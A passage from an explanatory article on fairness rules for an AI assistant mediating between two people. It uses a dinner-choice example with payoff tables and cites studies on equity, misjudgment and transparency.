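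The researchers then tried an equity rule, which aims to make what people get out of the work proportional to the ability they bring to it. Seven people rated its fairness 5.00, against 4.86 for a robot that optimized only for efficiency, but that difference means little with so few people. All seven were the more capable member of their team, and Chang and colleagues say it is still an open question how the less capable member would see the rule. This matters because rewarding people in proportion to their ability could leave a disabled teammate with less.

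### When the assistant misjudges someone

The assistant usually can't be sure whether Ana can change. It can follow her from the start, or test her by proposing Ben's dish twice and then follow her if she still refuses. The table shows the results, with Ana's payoff first.

| | Assistant follows Ana | Assistant tests Ana |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana can change** | 30, 10 | 16, 16 |
| **Ana cannot change** | 30, 10 | 24, 8 |

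The rules differ in how much a mistake matters. If the assistant wants the highest total, it makes no difference what it believes about Ana, because following her always produces 40 and testing her always produces 32. If it wants the best expected result for Ben, it should test Ana when the probability p that she can change satisfies

16p + 8(1 − p) > 10,

which means p must be above 0.25. Wrongly following her costs Ben 6 points, and wrongly testing her costs him 2 and Ana 6.

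The equal-results and reciprocity rules are much riskier. An assistant that wrongly believes Ana can change may keep proposing Ben's dish, hoping she will eventually give way. After ten stalemates, she has lost 30 points and Ben has lost 10. Making an exception for people who can't change prevents this, but then Ana can gain 14 points by pretending to have an allergy.

When the assistant tries to equalize burdens, it can also go wrong by misjudging how hard it is for Ana to adapt. Suppose giving way is four times as hard for her as for Ben, but the assistant assumes it is equally hard for both. It asks each of them to give way five times, so Ana's burden is 20 and Ben's is 5. Asking Ana to give way twice and Ben eight times would have given each a burden of 8.

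A longer relationship strengthens the case for testing. Over 100 evenings, Ben still loses only 2 points from two stalemates, but he gains 96 if Ana starts taking turns. The assistant should then test her if there is more than about a 2% chance that she can change. If the true figure were 5%, it would test everyone, and 19 out of 20 would be unable to change. Two missed dinners may be tolerable, but putting the same pressure on someone with a speech impairment every time they start using a new service is not. Asking Ana why she refuses would often make the test unnecessary.

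A guaranteed minimum share of turns also limits the damage. In the Tetris experiment, an algorithm without one could rate a player as weak after a few bad turns and then rarely choose them again, leaving them little chance to correct that rating. A 25% minimum gives that player at least seven of the 30 turns, which protects them and gives the algorithm better evidence.

Mistakes may also mostly favour the people who adapt most easily. In the model that Hu and colleagues studied, when a decision-maker chooses the best single cut-off, anyone wrongly accepted comes from the group that adapts easily, and anyone wrongly rejected comes from the group that finds adapting hard.

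Even a rule that is fair in theory can fail if the AI misunderstands what people want. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, asked people about divisions made by algorithms mathematically proven to be fair. About a third thought the results were less than fair. The algorithms often left out some of the ways people think about fairness, and people made mistakes when expressing their preferences as numbers.

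The assistant could help Ana and Ben catch such errors by telling them which rule it is using and what it believes about each of them. This may not make them feel more fairly treated, since Esch and colleagues found that transparency alone did not improve people's ratings of an AI. But it would let Ana mention her allergy and Ben say he has never liked her favourite dish.
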